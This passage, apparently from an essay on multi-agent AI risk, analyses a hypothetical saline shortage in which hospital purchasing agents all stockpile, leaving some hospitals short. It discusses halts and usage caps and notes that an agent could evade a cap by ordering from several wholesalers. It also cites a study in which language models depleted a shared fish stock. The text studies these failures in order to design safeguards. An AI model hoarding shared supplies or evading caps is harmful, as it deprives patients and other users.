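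Each agent orders 1,400 extra bags. The warehouse can fill about 140 of these orders before it is empty. If the hospitals then share the factory's reduced output equally, each gets 50 bags a day. The 140 hospitals whose agents were faster still have about 600 bags each at the end of the month. The other 60 run out of reserves after two weeks and have only half of what they need for the remaining 16 days.

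Nobody needed to run short, because the wholesaler could have given every hospital 80 bags a day, and both its stock and the hospitals' reserves would have lasted more than a month. No agent malfunctioned, and any purchasing manager might have placed the same order.

Reid and colleagues describe an experiment by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language models shared a renewable resource, such as a fish stock. With neutral instructions, the models quickly used it up in most rounds, although they could have sustained it.

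In the saline example, a trigger for a halt would be easy to find, because orders jump from 20,000 bags to 300,000 in a day, far more than even a bad flu season would explain. A short halt would also be fairly safe, because each hospital has a week's supply, but after a week it would start to harm patients. Reserves therefore limit how long anyone can stop the agents in a supply chain.

A cap based on past use works better than a long halt because saline keeps reaching hospitals. Manufacturers already use such caps. In 2024 a hurricane flooded a North Carolina factory that made about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in the United States. Its owner, Baxter, limited how much each hospital could order, partly to prevent stockpiling.

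With several wholesalers, an agent could get around the cap by ordering 80 bags from each. To prevent this, the wholesalers could share their order records, or the factory could set the limits itself, since it makes all the saline. A physical supply chain may thus have a single point of control even when the agents' messages and payments don't pass through one.

The wholesaler shouldn't reopen with an auction, as an exchange does, because the first new bags would go to the hospitals with the most money. It would be better to raise every hospital's allowance gradually as deliveries recover, with extra for any hospital about to run out.
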